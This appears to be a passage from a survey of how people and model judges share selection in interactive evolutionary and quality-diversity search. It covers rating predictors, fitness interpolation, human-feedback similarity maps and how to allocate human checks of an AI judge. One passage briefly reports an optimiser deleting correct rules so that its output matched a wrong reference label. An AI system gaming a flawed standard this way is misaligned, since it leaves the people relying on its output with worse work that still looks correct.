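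In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) argue that models that describe a culture also change it, so their predictions can get worse even as their descriptions get better. The argument is conceptual, and they do not measure taste.

If taste does follow the models, a judge could agree with people more every year without improving, because the people had moved towards the judge. To test whether taste follows the models, researchers could randomly assign people to spend several months seeing pictures selected either by a model or by other people. Both groups would then rate the same new pictures, drawn from neither source. Comparing these ratings with ones from before the experiment would show which group had changed.

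### Should the standard stay fixed?

A fixed standard makes results from different years comparable, and the search can't gradually change it. Wahi therefore recommends keeping a frozen set of test cases out of the optimiser's reach. But a frozen standard also preserves its mistakes. In one of Wahi's systems, a wrong reference label led the optimiser to delete correct rules so that its output would match the label.

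A standard that changes during training can account for faults that nobody expected. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that adds criteria while a model is training. Some of the new criteria rewarded evidence and practicality, and some penalized padding an answer with too many details. A list fixed before training might have omitted this penalty and so rewarded padding. The evidence is qualitative, since a language model sorted the new criteria into themes.

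A search can select with the current standard and also score a sample of results with the original one. When the two sets of scores diverge, someone still has to decide whether the change is learning or drift. It is learning if people have found a better way to say what they value and would apply it to the old candidates too, and drift if they have only got used to what the search produces.

The programmers who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realised that one odd entry does little harm, or they may have lowered their standards because the model kept making the mistake. Showing them lists from a better model, with only proper nouns, would help to tell which explanation is right. If they went back to the strict rule, they had probably been adapting to the model's faults.

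## Sharing the selecting between people and models

Only people can tell whether an AI judge has drifted from what they value, but a program can generate far more candidates than people can judge. Researchers have therefore divided the selecting between people and models in several ways. Besides their taste, people can contribute their disagreements with each other, their ability to notice interesting results nobody asked for, and a veto over bad results. No arrangement so far keeps all of these.

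### Predicting a user's ratings

Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, used an ordinary evolutionary search with numerical goals to design a vibrating part for tiny machines. From time to time, a person reviewed the designs and promoted, demoted or ignored each one. To save effort, the program filled in these ratings in advance and the person corrected them where necessary. The program used four hand-written rules to demote designs with faults such as beams meeting at very sharp angles.

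In nine sessions with six people, the program's mark matched the user's final one 77% of the time, compared with about 56% if every design had been left unmarked. Users changed an average of 32 marks per session, and would have had to change 62 without the rules. The rules saved them clicks, but they still had to look at all of the roughly 140 designs.

The rules could only demote designs. Kamalian and colleagues looked for a rule for promoting them but found none, because the features of promoted designs also appeared in designs that users had demoted or ignored. The program therefore took over much of the demoting, while people still had to spot the promising designs, about 8% of the total.

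The 77% may also be too high. The rules matched these users better than the ratings the researchers had tuned them on (73%), and Kamalian and colleagues suspect that some users accepted marks they would not have chosen themselves. Hiding the suggestions in half of the sessions would have tested this.

Other predictors decide which candidates the user sees at all. In a method from Takagi's group, a neural network learns from the user's ratings and scores 200 candidates per generation, and the user rates only the top 20. Because people rate candidates relative to the rest of the generation, the network can't directly compare ratings from different generations. Wang and Takagi (2005), in *Improving the Performance of Predicting Users' Subjective Evaluation Characteristics*, correct for this by carrying a few candidates over into the next generation, where the user rates them again. If l candidates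 carry over, with old ratings f and new ratings f′, every rating in the new generation changes by

correction = average of (f − f′) over the l candidates

If a user rated three images 5, 4 and 4 at first and 3, 2 and 2 the second time, the program adds 2 to every new rating. This works if the user has become stricter, but if the user now likes that kind of image less, the correction hides the change because the old favourites keep their high scores.

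In simulations, the correction made the search faster. Training on recent ratings also worked better than training on all of them. But the simulated user's target never changed, so this doesn't show that recent ratings help a program follow changing tastes.

In *User Fatigue Reduction by an Absolute Rating Data-trained Predictor in IEC*, Wang, Wang and Takagi (2006) then had five women search 1,486 fashion images for ones that looked "light", "heavy" or "energetic". Six other people counted the satisfying images in the results. The paper concludes that the predictor helped, but its table, as labelled, shows the search without a predictor winning 71 of 90 comparisons. The labels are probably swapped, since four of the five searchers also preferred the version with the predictor. Even so, the 90 comparisons cover only 15 pairs of searches. No search used a predictor without the correction,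 so the experiment can't show whether the correction matters to people.

The user never sees the 180 candidates that the network ranks lowest in each generation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor can reduce variety.

### Borrowing other people's ratings

A predictor has little data on a new user in the first few generations, which may be most of the session. Henmi, Iwashita and Takagi (2006), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation with Evaluation Characteristics of Multi-IEC Users*, suggest starting with models of earlier users and choosing whichever best matches the new user's ratings so far. In their simulations, this sped up the search if the users were similar enough.

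To measure how similar real users are, they also had groups of 10 or 11 people rate 15 items on a five-point scale. The typical gap between two people's ratings was 1.1 points for the machine designs, 1.5 for the lighting of a computer-generated scene and 1.9 for how much they liked a logo. Two people rating at random, using all five scores equally, would differ by about 2.0. Borrowed ratings should therefore work for engineering, where people share rules of thumb, but for logos one person's ratings are almost no help in predicting another's.

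### Spreading one choice over a population

*Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, by Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, describes a program that requires less input from the user. It shows nine candidates from a population of 100, and the user picks the best. The program then gives every other candidate a fitness based on its similarity to that pick, a method called fitness interpolation.

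Quiroz and colleagues tested the method with a simulated user and strings of 100 zeros and ones, where more ones were better. A candidate's fitness was 100 minus the number of positions in which it differed from the pick. Twenty picks did as well as an ordinary search in which the user rated ten candidates in each of 20 generations. They call this a tenfold saving, but a user who picks from nine candidates 20 times still looks at 180 candidates, compared with 200 in the ordinary search.

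The table shows the best result after 20 picks. The "diverse" display takes one candidate from each of nine clusters. In the last row, the simulated user misjudges each string by a random error with a standard deviation of 2.

| When the user picks | Top nine shown | Random nine shown | Diverse nine shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every generation | 70.0 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Every tenth generation | 76.2 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
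| Every tenth, with errors | 64.6 | 72.5 | 72.7 |

Showing the top nine works best if the user picks in every generation and makes no mistakes. It does worse than the other displays when the user picks less often, and much worse when the user makes errors. The top nine are the candidates most like the last pick, so after a bad pick the user sees only near-copies of it. A random or diverse display lets the user recover by picking something different.

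Interpolation favors strings similar to the user's pick. If the pick has 58 ones, a copy with one digit changed gets a fitness of 99, while the perfect string gets only 58. The search can still improve in small steps, but it would probably discard a sudden large improvement before the user saw it.

### Asking people what counts as different

People can also help by defining the niches in a quality-diversity search. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, show an evaluator three candidates and ask whether the second or the third is more like the first. The program reduces each candidate's features to a point z on a map, usually with two axes. If the evaluator says that candidate 2 is closer to candidate 1 than candidate 3 is, training reduces

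loss = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where D is distance on the map and m is a margin. The loss is zero once candidate 3 is farther from candidate 1 than candidate 2 is by at least m. MAP-Elites then uses regions of this map as its cells.

The evaluator never has to name the axes. In one test, the program looked for ways to move a robot arm to as many positions as possible. With 1,000 similarity judgements for 100,000 candidates, the search scored 72.5 out of 100 for quality and coverage. It scored 74.8 when the researchers supplied the true axes, and the best method without feedback scored 53.0. Collecting all the judgements at the start gave only 54.5, because the random early candidates were a poor guide to what the search found later. The final archive scored only 56.4, because the learned map didn't have a separate cell for everything the search had found.

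A formula produced those 1,000 answers from the arm's true positions. The method still beat the alternatives when Ding and colleagues reversed a random 20% of the answers, but people's mistakes are unlikely to be random. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) also used a formula to answer 25,000 questions about which two of three candidates were most alike and which two differed most.

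Human judgements played a larger but indirect part in Ding and colleagues' test on pictures. The test used 10,000 judgements from DreamSim, a model trained on people's answers about 20,000 sets of three images. In a blind comparison with pictures from an ordinary image generator, 67% of responses rated the new method's pictures as more varied, and 25% chose the generator's. People also preferred the new method's pictures, by 58% to 32%. These responses are better evidence than DreamSim's measurements, which could share the map's errors.

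The method learns from people how different pictures are, but it doesn't use their taste, because CLIP scored quality by how well each picture matched the prompt. It also loses disagreements between people, because it uses one map for everyone. If one person groups masks by colour and another by expression, the program looks for a compromise.

People may not separate variety from quality, either. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), evaluators rated sets of five stories. One method's stories averaged 1.8 out of 5 for quality, and people ranked that method lower for variety than the automatic measure did. The researchers suspect that people give less weight to differences between bad stories. If so, human judgements could help prevent noise patterns from being counted as variety.

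A model can judge novelty more cheaply than people can, but the archive may grow without becoming broader. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, a language model decided whether each new entry was novel. After about 100 evaluations, the archive kept growing but the average distance between its entries hardly changed, probably because the new entries fell within the range the archive already covered.

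### Choosing from what a model lets through

In *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, Hall and Yaman (2024) used a model to screen mutations before people rated the images. Their image generator was trained on 81,444 artworks. To mutate an image, the program tried 100 small changes one after another and kept each change only if a model trained on ratings of photographs scored the result higher. Five people then rated the 15 images in each generation from 1 to 10, and each image's average rating became its fitness. Over 25 generations, each person rated about 375 images, while the model judged roughly 18,000 variants, an estimate based on the stated mutation rate.

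People's selections led to more attractive images, but Hall and Yaman could not confirm that participants found the model's filtering better than chance. The model was trained on photographs, so it may have been the wrong filter for paintings. In this arrangement, people can still choose by their own taste and reject any variant they see, but they cannot recover one that the model has discarded. Averaging the ratings favours safe images, though the program preserves some variety by replacing one of any two very similar images with a random new one.

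### Writing the prompt and inspecting the results

An artist can let a model make every individual choice and control only the instructions. In Krol and McCormack's study, the artist wrote the prompt, set the strictness of selection and the amount of mutation, and looked at the results. Krol and McCormack also describe a 2025 London exhibition in which Latham, Todd and Banarse went further, leaving "aesthetic and content decisions" to Google's Gemini, which selected among forms from their generative system.

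This arrangement uses only the part of a person's taste that they can put into words. The artist wanted the model to learn what particular terms meant for this drawing program, since "dense" or "insect-like" might mean something different there than in ordinary photographs. The artist can still be surprised to some extent, because they may like a result that the prompt did not describe. But liking it doesn't affect the search unless the artist can also breed from it.

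A veto is also more useful during the search than at the end. Rejecting a dark drawing at the end keeps it out of an exhibition, but by then the whole population may be dark, even if the artist has asked for lighter drawings. Deleting the darkest drawings every few generations, before they breed, would take few judgements and would not depend on the model understanding the instruction.

### Spending 300 judgements on 30,000 candidates

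Suppose a search produces 30,000 candidates and one person has time to judge 300 of them, or 1%. The person would want to keep 600 of the 30,000 but doesn't know which. Two model judges, A and B, have each accepted 1,500:

| Verdict | Candidates | Good ones |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 500 | 300 |
| Only A accepts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Only B accepts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Both reject | 27,500 | 100 |

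Suppose also that A ranks candidates well enough for 60% of its top 300 to be good. The person could judge those 300, a random sample of all 30,000, or a random sample of the 2,000 on which A and B disagree. On average, they would find:

| Candidates judged | Good ones found | Found although A rejected them | Found although both rejected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 300 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| A's top 300 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
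| 300 disagreements | 30 | 15 | 0 |

The person finds by far the most good candidates by judging A's top 300, and this would be the right choice for someone who needs 100 good pictures by tomorrow. But it can't show what A has missed, because the person would see the same 300 pictures and give the same verdicts whether A had rejected no good candidates or 2,000 of them. The 60% success rate would look like proof that A works well, since only 2% of the collection is good. Retraining A on those verdicts could change what it rejects, but nobody would have checked whether the change was right.

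A random sample of 300 candidates can reveal A's mistakes, but inefficiently. It has about a 13% chance of missing all 200 good candidates that A rejected. Even if all 300 in the sample were bad, up to 1% of the candidates it was drawn from, or about 300, could still be good at the usual 95% confidence level.

Judging the cases where A and B disagree finds seven times as many of A's mistakes as judging a random sample, because B has already narrowed the search. This depends on B making different mistakes from A, which is not guaranteed even if B comes from another developer. Judging only disagreements also misses anything that both judges reject, so random sampling is still necessary.

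For an open-ended search, a sensible division might be 150 judgements for A's favourites, 100 for disagreements and 50 for random candidates. This would find about 100 good candidates, including five that A rejected. Those five may be disproportionately important, because the search can breed only from candidates that are kept. The exact split is a guess, and no published study of interactive evolution seems to have compared different splits.

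The number of people judging also matters. Three hundred verdicts from one person reflect only that person's taste. If ten people judge 30 candidates each, and every candidate that any of them likes may breed, the search also keeps candidates they disagree about, as Picbreeder did. But a program then has only 30 verdicts from which to learn each person's taste.
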